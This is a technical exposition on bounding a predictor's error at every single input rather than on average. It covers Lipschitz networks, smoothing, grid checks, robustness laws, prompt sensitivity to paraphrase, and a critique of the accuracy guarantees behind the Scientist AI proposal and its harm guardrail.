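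Keeping the bound small is easier on smaller tasks. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached a lower loss on Shakespeare's text than a larger published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. On CIFAR-10 images, they compared two simple networks, both about 45% accurate, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The network with the smaller bound kept more of its accuracy under attack.

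A developer could also lower the Lipschitz constant of the scores by dividing them all by the same number greater than 1. This leaves every predicted label unchanged but changes the probabilities. For example, dividing a log-odds score of 4 by 10 lowers the probability from 98% to 60%. If the probabilities have to be right, rescaling reduces steepness only by adding error.

Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable? Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, give a reason to think that the architecture itself is not the obstacle. Their attention layer moves a token $x$ to

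$$x-\eta\sum_i w_i(x)\,Ay_i,$$

where the $y_i$ are the tokens in the context, $A$ is a matrix and the weights $w_i(x)$ are proportional to $e^{\langle x,Ay_i\rangle}$. The derivative of the sum with respect to $x$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors $Ay_i$ under these weights. If no $Ay_i$ is longer than $\rho$, the eigenvalues of that matrix lie between 0 and $\rho^2$, so those of the layer's derivative lie between $1-\eta\rho^2$ and 1. Choosing $\eta\le2/\rho^2$ keeps them between $-1$ and 1, which makes the layer 1-Lipschitz in $x$.

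Furuya and colleagues prove that deep transformers of this kind can approximate, to any accuracy on a bounded domain, every function that is 1-Lipschitz in $x$ and Lipschitz in the context. The result holds regardless of the number of tokens. The theorem shows that such networks can represent these functions, but it gives no training method for finding a good one. For changes to the context, it guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is finite, so the constant may be large.

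### Averaging over a ball

A developer can also leave a rough predictor as it is and smooth its output. Define

$$\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{v_d r^d}\int_{B(x,r)}\hat f(u)\,du,$$

the average of $\hat f$ over the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. Since $\hat f=f^*+g$, the error of the new predictor at $x$ is the average of $g(u)$ over the ball plus the average of $f^*(u)-f^*(x)$.

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and the density is at least $c$ throughout the ball if the ball lies inside the domain. Therefore

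$$\left(\frac{1}{v_d r^d}\int_{B(x,r)}g(u)\,du\right)^2\;\le\;\frac{1}{v_d r^d}\int_{B(x,r)}g(u)^2\,du\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon^2}{c\,v_d r^d}.$$

Write $L^*$ for the target's Lipschitz constant. The target changes by at most $L^*r$ within the ball, so

$$|\bar f(x)-f^*(x)|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{c\,v_d r^d}}+L^*r.$$

This is the neighbourhood bound from the section on the cone, with $L^*$ in place of $L$. The original predictor can be as steep as it likes, or even jump. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives the best radius,

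$$r=\left(\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{2L^*\sqrt{c\,v_d}}\right)^{2/(d+2)},$$

and at that radius the bound equals $(1+2/d)\,L^*r$. The largest error is again at most a constant times $\varepsilon^{2/(d+2)}$.

In one dimension this works well. Take the spike of height 1 and half-width 0.000001, for which $\varepsilon\approx0.0008$, and suppose $L^*=1$. The best radius is 0.0044, and the bound on the error away from the ends of the interval falls from 1 to 0.013. (The spike itself adds only about 0.0001 to the averaged output.)

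Averaging removes the condition on the predictor but not those on density and dimension. In ten dimensions, with uniform inputs and $L^*=1$, an average error of 0.001 gives a radius of 0.38 and a bound of 0.46. To bring the bound down to 0.1, the average error must be about $10^{-7}$. In 3,072 dimensions, the first term is small only if the radius is about 13 or more, so a bound of 0.1 requires a target that changes by less than 0.008 per unit of distance. Near a corner, the first term grows by a factor of up to $2^{d/2}$.

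Taking the median over the ball has a similar effect. By Chebyshev's inequality, errors above $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon/\sqrt{c\,v_d r^d}$ occupy less than half of the ball, so the median's error is at most that amount plus $L^*r$. The bound holds however large those errors are, which matters for predictors whose outputs have no upper limit.

### Randomized smoothing

In high dimensions nobody can compute the average exactly, so developers estimate it by random sampling. Randomized smoothing runs the predictor on many copies of the input, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every coordinate. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used this method to certify that a classifier's label cannot change within a given distance of the input.

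Let $p(x)$ be the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ gets a particular label. Now move from $x$ to a point $x'$ at distance $t$. Among all sets of inputs that have probability $p(x)$ under the noise around $x$, a half-space that faces directly away from $x'$ loses the most probability. For that half-space, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ falls by exactly $t/\sigma$. So for any classifier,

$$\Phi^{-1}(p(x'))\;\ge\;\Phi^{-1}(p(x))-\frac{t}{\sigma},$$

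and the label keeps a majority at every distance below $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$.

Certifying a larger distance at the same noise level $\sigma$ takes many more runs. If all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, the developer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that $p(x)$ is at least $0.001^{1/n}$. The certified distance is then $1.5\sigma$ for 100 copies, $3.2\sigma$ for 10,000 and $4.35\sigma$ for a million. The attack on CIFAR-10 images described earlier covers a distance of about 1.72. Certifying that distance with 10,000 runs requires $\sigma\approx0.54$, which is noise of 137 brightness steps out of 255 on each value. The classifier must also give the same label to all 10,000 noisy copies.

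The certificate concerns only whether the label is stable. A smoothed classifier can give a wrong label and keep it throughout a large ball.

A pointwise guarantee on probabilities depends on the slope of $p(x)$, which is at most $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})\approx0.4/\sigma$. This limit does not depend on the dimension, but the effect of the noise on the target does. A noise vector has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$, so smoothing can shift the answer by about $L^*\sigma\sqrt d$. To reach the constant of 0.0028 that the averaged bound required for the cube of 32 by 32 colour images, a developer would need noise with a standard deviation of about 140, although pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

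Estimating an average probability to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence takes about 38,000 runs per question, by Hoeffding's inequality. That number does not depend on the dimension either.

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning II*, move this sampling cost into training. A classical repair for a predictor $q$ that is steep in places replaces it by

$$h(x)=\inf_y\left\{q(y)+\|x-y\|\right\},$$

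which is 1-Lipschitz and never exceeds $q$. However, computing $h$ requires a search over the whole space, and a single narrow downward spike in $q$ turns into a wide cone in $h$. Lange and colleagues let nearby random points vote, so that a low value counts fully only if at least half of the points support it. A final smoothing step makes the result exactly 1-Lipschitz.

For Gaussian inputs and a 1-Lipschitz target, their method returns a 1-Lipschitz predictor with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$, which gives both the smoothness and the average accuracy that the conversion requires. The number of samples and the running time are $(d+1)$ raised to a power that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. This is manageable for a fixed, moderate $\varepsilon$, but the conversion requires a very small one. Even if the power were only $1/\varepsilon$, an average error of 0.01 in ten dimensions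 would take about $10^{104}$ samples.

### Training on noisy inputs

Smoothing evaluates the original predictor at noisy inputs, which may be very unlikely under the input distribution. For the 32 by 32 colour images, noise with $\sigma=0.1$ almost always moves an image a distance of 5.3 to 5.8. The obvious response is to add the same noise during training.

Let $\varepsilon_\sigma$ be the average error on noisy inputs, and suppose that a clean input $x$ has probability $q$. Noisy copies of $x$ then make up at least a fraction $q$ of the noisy distribution, so the error of the smoothed predictor at $x$ is at most

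$$\frac{\varepsilon_\sigma}{\sqrt q}+L^*\sigma\sqrt d.$$

A rare input is still rare after the noise, but the bound no longer needs a density on the ball around it.

Noise also fills gaps in the input distribution, though only close to the data. Suppose the inputs in the earlier example are uniform on the left half of $[0,1]$. Noise raises the density at $x=1$ from zero to 0.0000006 when $\sigma=0.1$, and to 0.045 when $\sigma=0.25$.

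If the developer adds noise to an input but keeps the answer observed at the clean input, the best predictor for the noisy data is no longer $f^*$. For example, suppose the clean inputs are standard Gaussian, $f^*(x)=x$, and $\sigma=0.5$. Under squared loss, training with unlimited data produces the function $0.8x$, which is wrong by 0.6 at $x=3$. A developer who can compute the correct answer at the noisy input, for instance with a simulator, avoids this bias.

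### Checking a grid

The third method needs no input distribution at all. Suppose the developer measures the error at a set of points and finds that it never exceeds $\delta$. If every point of the domain lies within a distance $h$ of a measured one, then

$$M\;\le\;\delta+L\,h.$$

Engineers use this argument in control. To prove that a controller brings a machine to rest, they can train a network to represent an energy-like quantity that must fall along every path. They can use the equations of motion to check this condition at any state, so they check it on a grid and require a margin at each point large enough to ensure that the condition also holds between points.

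On the unit cube, a grid with $m$ points in each direction, placed at the centres of equal cells, has $h=\sqrt d/(2m)$. The table gives the number of points needed for $M\le0.1$ if the error at the grid points is at most 0.05.

| Dimension $d$ | Grid points for $L=1$ | Grid points for $L=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 20,164 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 1.6 billion |
| 10 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | $10^{25}$ |

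At a million evaluations per second, evaluating the grid for $d=4$ and $L=10$ takes 27 minutes, and evaluating the one for $d=10$ and $L=1$ takes about 36 years. Random points do no better. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that with $N$ uniform samples the error bound falls like $(\log N/N)^{1/d}$, down to a floor that depends on measurement noise.

De Oliveira and colleagues' three-dimensional system illustrates why a pointwise bound is useful. When a simulation follows a learned velocity step by step, errors can carry it to positions that are rare in the training data. They show that if the true system is stable in a suitable sense, a small velocity error at every position keeps the whole simulated path close to the true one. In their 10-second simulations, the mean squared error of the constrained network's paths stayed below 0.001, while the ordinary network's rose above 0.1. In one example,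 the ordinary network's path came to rest in the wrong place.

The proven bound is much weaker than these results. It uses the sum of the predictor's and the target's Lipschitz constants, about 5.4 + 5.3 = 10.7. A typical position in the domain is about 0.5 from the nearest training sample, so the bound there is about 5, while the largest test error was 0.34. Proving that the error is at most 0.34 everywhere would take a grid of about 6 million points.

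The target's constant is also hard to obtain from data. De Oliveira and colleagues take the steepest slope between any two training samples, 4.33, as a lower bound for it. The equations in this example are simple enough to calculate the true value, 5.29. A developer who used 4.33 as the constant would claim a guarantee that the data do not support.

### The price in model size

Smooth networks may also have to be large. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that a network with few parameters cannot fit noisy labels closely without becoming steep, a result they call the universal law of robustness. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) restates the theorem with its three assumptions. First, the labels contain noise of variance $\tau^2>0$. Second, the network has $p$ parameters of moderate size, and small changes in them change its output only slightly. Third, the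 input distribution satisfies isoperimetry, which means that any Lipschitz function of a random input stays close to its mean. Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1 are an example.

Suppose that such a network's mean squared error on $n$ training samples is at most $\tau^2-\eta$. This is below the noise level, so the network has partly memorized the noise. Then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms,

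$$\hat L\;\ge\;\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

If a function is fixed before the data are seen, isoperimetry implies that its values vary by only about $\hat L/\sqrt d$, so its average product with $n$ random noise terms is typically about $\hat L/\sqrt{nd}$. The probability that this average reaches $\eta$ is about $e^{-nd\eta^2/\hat L^2}$. A class with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. One of them can match the noise that well only if $p$ is at least about $nd\eta^2/\hat L^2$, and solving for $\hat L$ gives the bound.

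A network can memorize $n$ labels with about $n$ parameters, but the bound requires about $nd$ parameters to do so smoothly. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. Making the network ten times flatter requires 100 times as many parameters.

Real images may not satisfy isoperimetry in all 3,072 dimensions. Wu and colleagues drop the assumption and prove a weaker lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, $\eta\sqrt{n/p}$, for any distribution on a bounded domain. They point out that networks can fit CIFAR-10 robustly with about a million parameters, far fewer than 154 million. An intrinsic dimension of 26 would also explain this, since $50{,}000\times26$ is 1.3 million. With its constant of 1/32, the weaker bound is only 0.007 for a network with a million parameters, even when $\eta=1$, so it rules out little at this scale.

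Wu and colleagues also prove that $\hat L$ is at least a constant times $\eta\,n^{1/d}$ for every class of functions, however many parameters it has. The bound grows with $n$ because neighbouring inputs get closer together while their noisy labels still differ. For $n=50{,}000$, the factor $n^{1/d}$ is 224 in two dimensions, 1.5 in 26 and 1.004 in 3,072, so this growth matters in low dimensions but is negligible for images.

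Later papers extend the law. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists a generalization of it from squared loss to a family of losses that includes the common classification losses. Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, weakens the isoperimetry assumption and allows mixtures of distributions, predictors with several outputs, and dependent samples. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses an earlier conjecture that places no limit on the size of the weights.

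For classifiers, the Lipschitz constant of the scores is a poor measure, because a developer can rescale the scores without changing any label. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use the average distance from an input to the nearest input with a different predicted label. They prove that, under isoperimetry, a classifier that fits noisy labels with about $n$ parameters has an average distance at most on the order of $1/\sqrt d$, and that a larger distance requires about $nd$ parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances. But even when the average distance is large, some inputs can lie very close to the boundary, just as a small average error permits a few large errors.

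These theorems show that a large network is necessary for a smooth fit to noisy labels, but not that it is sufficient. Von Berg and colleagues cite a result that size is sufficient in one simplified model of training but not in another.

The law applies only to a predictor whose training error is below the noise level, and converting a small average error into a small error at every input does not require such a close fit. A predictor equal to $f^*$ has a training error of about $\tau^2$, zero average error, and the same steepness as the target. The law therefore does not apply if a developer stops training before the network memorizes the noise.

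### When the target changes abruptly

All of these methods make the predictor smooth, but the conversion requires a smooth error function. Suppose the target contains the narrow spike from the first section, and the predictor always returns 0. The predictor is perfectly smooth, but the errors are the same as before, and smoothing the predictor cannot remove them.

A more common case is a threshold. The right to vote, as a function of age, jumps from 0 to 1 on one birthday. Any continuous predictor is wrong by at least 0.5 arbitrarily close to such a jump. With uniform inputs on $[0,1]$ and a jump in the middle, the best predictor with constant $\hat L$ rises linearly over a width of $1/\hat L$, and its mean squared error is $1/(12\hat L)$. For $\hat L=10$ that is 0.0083. Raising $\hat L$ to 100 reduces it to 0.00083 and narrows the region of large errors, but the largest error is still 0.5.

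The target does not have to jump for this to happen. Suppose it rises by 1 over a distance of $1/L^*$, and the predictor's constant $\hat L$ is smaller than $L^*$. The predictor can rise by at most $\hat L/L^*$ over the same distance, so its error at one end or the other is at least

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\hat L}{L^*}\right).$$

With $L^*=100$ and $\hat L=10$, this is 0.45.

The experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues shows a mild version of this problem. When they limited the network's constant to the estimate of 4.33, which is below the target's true constant of 5.29, the largest test error was between 0.54 and 0.61 for Sandwich layers. With a limit of 5.37, it was 0.34. Other differences in training may account for part of the gap, but a network with the lower limit cannot match the target where it is steepest.

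When the labels do not come from a Lipschitz function, Lange and colleagues guarantee only that the average error is within $\varepsilon$ of the best Lipschitz predictor's. Near a jump, that best predictor is also wrong by at least 0.5, so more data does not help there.

The separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured in the standard image collections suggests that a smooth predictor can be correct on the images themselves. For other tasks, the developer needs to know something about the target. If the developer knows where the target jumps, as with a voting age, they can split the domain there, fit a separate smooth predictor on each side, and apply the conversion to each part. If the location is unknown, a smooth predictor may miss the jump and still have a small average error.

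## Text inputs and guarantees for single questions

The earlier bound on the error at an input $x$, $\varepsilon/\sqrt q+Lr$, still holds when the inputs are written questions. Here $q$ is the total probability of the questions within distance $r$ of $x$, which is defined once a developer chooses a distance between strings of text. Written questions have no coordinates, and so no volume, density or derivatives, but the bound doesn't require them.

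For a yes-or-no question, $|g(x)|$ is again the gap between the predicted and the correct probability of "yes".

With $r=0$, the ball contains only the question as worded. Suppose the question has 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a one-in-ten chance of following the ones before it. That exact string has a probability of $10^{-20}$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is 10 million, which is uninformative because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1. A useful guarantee needs a ball that includes other strings, and the choice of distance determines which ones.

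### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. Different strings are at least 1 apart, and the sizes of two errors differ by at most 1, so the Lipschitz condition with $L=1$ always holds and adds no information. Edit distance helps only if a single edit changes the size of the error by much less than 1.

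A single edit to a text often changes the correct probability by nearly 1. Suppose the statement "this drug is safe with alcohol" has a correct probability of 0.98. Inserting "not" lowers the correct probability to 0.02. If a predictor's output changes by at most 0.1 per edit, it must be wrong by at least 0.43 on one of the two statements.

A predictor can avoid this by jumping where the target jumps. If its probabilities for a statement and its negation always add up to 1, its errors on the two are equal in size and opposite in sign. The conversion uses only the size of the error, so the negated statement can count as a neighbour. This relation comes from logic, though, and two strings that differ by one word are not usually linked this way. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tests a similar relation by asking language models which of two entities has the larger value,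 then which has the smaller, and checking whether accuracy changes.

Edit distance can also be large between questions that mean the same thing. "Can I drink while I'm on ibuprofen?" and "Is alcohol safe with Advil?" have no words in common.

Most strings that are close to a question in edit distance add almost no probability to its neighbourhood. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token question has about two million neighbours one edit away, and nearly all of them are nonsense. Xu and colleagues studied a simpler neighbourhood, the texts made by adding one token to the end of a given text. They used LLaMA-2-7B to judge these texts and found that quality fell steadily as the added token went from the model's top-ranked next token to its fortieth.

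### Distance between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a word or text. Words or texts with similar uses are meant to have nearby embeddings. Each embedding is a point, so we can measure ordinary distances between words or texts.

Balasundaram and colleagues state a smoothness assumption for language in these terms. Each possible next word has a score that depends on the embedding of the text so far. The score changes by at most $L^*$ per unit of distance, apart from a deviation of at most $\eta$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For two texts at distance $\Delta$, each score then differs by at most $L^*\Delta+2\eta$. The logarithm of softmax's normalizing sum differs by at most the same amount, so the log-ratio of the two probabilities of any word is at most $2L^*\Delta+4\eta$. The KL divergence is an average of these log-ratios, which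 gives their theorem:

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\le\;2L^*\Delta+4\eta.$$

The log-odds of any event also change by at most $2L^*\Delta+4\eta$. A probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in its log-odds, so no event's probability changes by more than $L^*\Delta/2+\eta$. With $\eta=0.05$, the probabilities after two texts with identical embeddings can still differ by almost 0.05.

Text that a transformer generates satisfies the assumption with $\eta=0$, because the transformer computes its scores as products of the text's embedding with fixed word vectors. The assumption is not guaranteed for text that people write, but Balasundaram and colleagues give some evidence for it. They found that borrowing word counts from words with nearby embeddings consistently lowered the average log loss on Wikipedia text. However, the context in that experiment was a single word, and the average can improve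 even if some close pairs behave very differently.

Negation is again the difficult case. If the two statements about the drug have embeddings 0.1 apart, the target's constant is at least 9.6. If their embeddings coincide, any predictor that receives only the embedding has an error of at least 0.48 on one of them.

Rescaling the embeddings does not help, because multiplying them all by 10 divides the Lipschitz constant by 10 and makes all distances ten times longer, so $Lr$ stays the same for any given set of questions. The guarantee depends on how much the error varies over a ball that contains enough questions. Embeddings often have thousands of coordinates, so that ball may have to be large, as it was for images.

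*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a Taylor expansion to analyse pairs of prompts with the same meaning. To first order, the difference between a model's outputs for two prompts is at most the slope of the output times the distance between the model's internal representations of the prompts. A model can therefore answer two paraphrases differently because it represents them far apart or because its output changes steeply near those representations. The paper's upper bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, which is the tendency of a model's answers to change with the wording or layout of a prompt.

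### Treating paraphrases as one question

A third option is to ignore spelling and treat all wordings with the same meaning as a single question. The distance between two paraphrases is then zero, and the target is by definition the same for both.

Let $q$ be the total probability of all paraphrases of $x$, and suppose the error is the same on each. These paraphrases alone contribute $q\,g(x)^2$ to the mean squared error, so

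$$|g(x)|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt q}.$$

Take $\varepsilon=0.001$. For $q=10^{-4}$, a question that users ask about 100 times per million queries, the error is at most 0.1. For $q=10^{-9}$, the bound is 32 and gives no information. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 on this rarer question would require $\varepsilon$ to be about $3\times10^{-6}$, and therefore an excess log loss of at most $2\times10^{-11}$. Many questions with personal details are probably at least this rare, even if we count all wordings of a question together.

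Real predictors do not answer all paraphrases alike. Let $m$ be the average of the predictor's answers over the paraphrases, weighted by how often users choose each wording. The average error over the paraphrases is $m-f^*(x)$, and its size is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Adding the distance from $m$ to the answer at $x$ gives

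$$|g(x)|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt q}+|\hat f(x)-m|.$$

A developer can estimate the new term without knowing the correct answer. If the predictor returns 0.62 for the question as asked and 0.55 on average over its paraphrases, the bound for $q=10^{-4}$ rises from 0.1 to 0.17. Returning the average $m$ instead removes the extra term. This is the averaging method from the previous section, without the loss of accuracy caused by the target varying within the ball.

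However, the average has to weight each wording by how often users choose it. A developer would probably generate the paraphrases with a language model, which may favour wordings that users rarely choose. If some wordings are up to 100 times as common among the generated paraphrases as among the users' own, the bound on the error of $m$ becomes ten times larger.

Consistency across paraphrases does not guarantee a small error unless the paraphrases also have enough probability. If a predictor gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase, its inconsistency term is zero, and only $\varepsilon/\sqrt q$ limits its error.

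### How much rewording changes the answers

The largest reported effects come from older models. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between prompt formats with the same meaning. If both formats used the same test questions, at least 76% of the answers switched between right and wrong. For Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, the review cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best prompt and the worst, which scored 9.38%. According to the review, ordinary fine-tuning on instructions raises average performance but leaves most of the sensitivity to the prompt.

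Part of the measured sensitivity comes from the way researchers score answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They traced much of the variation to two scoring methods. One compares the probabilities a model gives the possible answers, and the other accepts only an exact string, so it can reject a correct answer that is worded unexpectedly. Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to prompt templates than researchers had believed.

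This is reassuring for someone who reads the model's written answer, but less so for a developer who needs a probability. A developer who takes that probability from the model's token probabilities is using the same numbers as the first scoring method. If those numbers change with the format of the prompt, the predictor's answer changes too, even when the written answer would stay the same.

Differences also remain in tasks where exact matching is not the obvious cause. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models selected 20 genes from a table of gene-activity measurements. Two similar prompts led to different selections from the same data. Each prompt gave very stable results when repeated, so asking the same question again would not have revealed the inconsistency. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so some of the change may have been appropriate.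 In that case, the target varies between the "paraphrases", and the bound needs a further term for that variation.

*Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) covers far more prompts, with 3.24 million combinations of prompt and example over 120 tasks and five chat models. It reports that changing a prompt's vocabulary, syntax or word forms could improve the models' median performance on a task. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier findings that extra spaces or polite phrases can change a model's predictions, and that the worst wording is often unpredictable even for strong models. A test with a dozen templates could easily miss the worst wording.

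These studies mostly measure accuracy or overlap between answers, which do not translate directly into the inconsistency term. An output that moves from 0.51 to 0.49 reverses a yes-or-no answer with a difference of only 0.02, while one that moves from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the answer at "yes" despite a difference of 0.4. Changes to individual answers can also cancel out in the overall accuracy, so two wordings that are each 80% accurate on yes-or-no questions can disagree on up to 40% of them.

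### Functions that transformers find hard to learn

Theory gives some reason to expect that transformers respond weakly to most small edits. For a function that takes a string of $n$ bits and returns yes or no, the sensitivity at a string is the number of single-bit changes that reverse the answer. Parity, which returns yes when the number of ones is odd, has sensitivity $n$ at every string. A function that returns the first bit has sensitivity 1. The majority function is in between, with an average sensitivity of about 8 over random strings of 100 bits.

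In 2020 Michael Hahn proved a limit on how much one input symbol can influence a transformer. Attention takes a weighted average over all $n$ tokens. If every attention score lies between $-a$ and $a$, no token can have a weight above $e^{2a}/n$. Changing one token therefore moves the average by at most a constant divided by $n$, and the change remains of order $1/n$ after a fixed number of further layers. Changing one bit always reverses a string's parity, so the difference between the network's outputs for "yes" and "no" must shrink towards zero as $n$ grows.

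Hahn and Rofin point out in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that the same argument predicts transformers should struggle to return the first bit of a long string, a task they learn well. The limit applies to transformers without layer normalization, a step that rescales each token's vector. A network can concentrate its attention on one token if it has that step, or if its attention scores grow with the length of the input. For example, one token among 1,000 gets half the total attention weight if its score is only 6.9 higher than the others.

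Hahn and Rofin attribute the difficulty to training instead. They show that transformers can represent highly sensitive functions, but only with parameter settings that are isolated from one another. On long inputs, a tiny change to those parameters tends to produce a very different function with much lower sensitivity, so training is unlikely to find such a setting and stay there. Older recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, do not have this difficulty.

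This is a tendency of training and does not bound the slope of any particular trained model. Low average sensitivity is also compatible with abrupt changes at rare inputs. For example, a function that returns "yes" only if all 20 bits are ones has an average sensitivity of about 0.00004, but at the all-ones string every single-bit change reverses the answer, which makes it a discrete version of the narrow spike. The slopes that Xu and colleagues measured in LLaMA-2-7B have a similar pattern, small for nearly all tokens and much larger for a few.

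A bias towards low sensitivity can also cause errors. The truth of a sentence with several nested negations depends on whether the number of negations is odd or even (a parity function). Adding one "not" reverses the truth value, so a predictor whose output barely changes in response will be smooth in edit distance but wrong about many such sentences.

### The Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI must answer single questions accurately. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, describe its aim as separating understanding of the world from any preference about how it should develop. The system should be intelligent but have few means of acting and no goals of its own. Here, the target $f^*$ is the Bayesian posterior that its predictor should match.

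*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* claims that a training loss of zero gives exactly the desired probabilities, and that this solution is unique apart from avoidable special cases. The predictor should converge to this solution as computing power increases. The paper acknowledges that unexpected behaviour could still occur with finite computing power.

Bengio and colleagues formally require this uniqueness, and also require the training objective $J$ to be a weighted average of losses on individual queries. If those losses are squared errors, $J$ equals $\varepsilon^2$ with the training weights as the input distribution. The error on a query of weight $w$ is then at most $\sqrt{J/w}$, a bound that gives no information if $w$ is below $J$.

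Bengio and colleagues also state that the error at each query approaches zero as training resources grow, but the errors may not all become small at the same time. For example, if the queries are numbered, a predictor could be completely wrong on query $t$ after training step $t$ and right on all others. Every query is eventually answered correctly, and $J$ approaches zero if the weight on query $t$ does, but the largest error is always 1.

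Their queries have a limited length, so there are finitely many of them, and a small enough $J$ makes the error small on every one. But the required $J$ is too small to be useful in practice. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ strings of 20 tokens. If each is a possible query, at least one has a weight of $10^{-94}$ or less, and guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 on that query would require $J$ to be below $10^{-96}$.

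A developer can choose the training weights because the predictor can train on generated queries. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that training can concentrate on cases where the current approximation is poor. But the weights must add up to 1, so if a billion unrelated questions have equal weight, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 on each still requires $\varepsilon\approx3\times10^{-6}$. Bengio and colleagues require a minimum total weight for safety-related queries. If that minimum is 10% and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the root-mean-square error over these queries is at most 0.0032, but the predictor can still be completely wrong on a single rare one.

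Even a small absolute error can matter for a guardrail. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 0.001 and the predictor returns 0.00001. The absolute error is less than 0.001, but the predicted log-odds are too low by 4.6. For rare harms, the pointwise error must be small compared with the probability of harm.

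### An assumption that would close the gap

The paraphrase bound suggests assuming that every safety-related query belongs to a group with a total training weight of at least $q_0$, and that errors within a group differ by at most $\Delta$. Every such query then has an error of at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt{q_0}+\Delta$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\Delta=0.02$, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 requires groups with a weight of at least 0.0011, or about one query in 900. Paraphrases of one specific question are unlikely to reach that weight, so the groups would have to include different questions whose answers depend on the same knowledge.

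Bengio and colleagues give a reason why errors might be shared in this way. They expect the predictor to learn a statement's meaning from everything that bears on it, including paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, because one shared representation compresses the data best. They treat this as a premise that developers should test in any real system, for instance by checking whether answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. Such tests can detect a large $\Delta$, but not a misunderstanding that affects the whole group equally. Only the group's training weight can limit that kind of misunderstanding.

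### The reply that harm needs many errors

Bengio and colleagues compare the rare overconfident answers that remain after training to the failures of well-established scientific theories when experiments reach untested conditions. For critical decisions, they recommend using safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high. A margin of 0.05 protects against errors up to 0.05, but not against a larger error on a rare query.

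Bengio and colleagues mainly reply that the harms they consider require many coordinated errors or very large ones. They group all possible predictors into bands with similar values of $J$. Let $R$ be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C$ be the largest factor by which training can raise the fraction in a band. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most $CR$. The proof is short once such a $C$ exists. It is harder to show that $R$ and $C$ are small, which Bengio and colleagues support with arguments about geometry and about the absence of any training signal that rewards harm.

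Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For 100 users to be seriously harmed, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, only a fraction $10^{-20{,}000}$ of the predictors make all 10,000 errors. Bengio and colleagues stress that this is only an illustration and that their theorem does not assume independence.

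Independent errors conflict with the assumption that would give a guarantee for single questions. If similar queries share their errors, the guardrail could misclassify all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and the fraction in the example would be 1% again. If the messages fell into ten independent groups of 1,000, with errors shared within each group, the fraction would be $10^{-20}$.

Errors shared by many queries do raise the training loss, because the weights of those queries add up. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the queries with errors of 0.5 or more can have a total weight of at most four in a million. If queries in deployment follow the training weights, up to about 4,000 in a billion could have errors this large. This is fewer than the 10,000 in the example, but a service that answers several billion queries could have more than 10,000.

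Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic misreading that favours harm would be dangerous, but argue that it must be rare among predictors with similar loss. They propose testing this by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones within narrow bands of $J$. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but the test cannot prove the claim.
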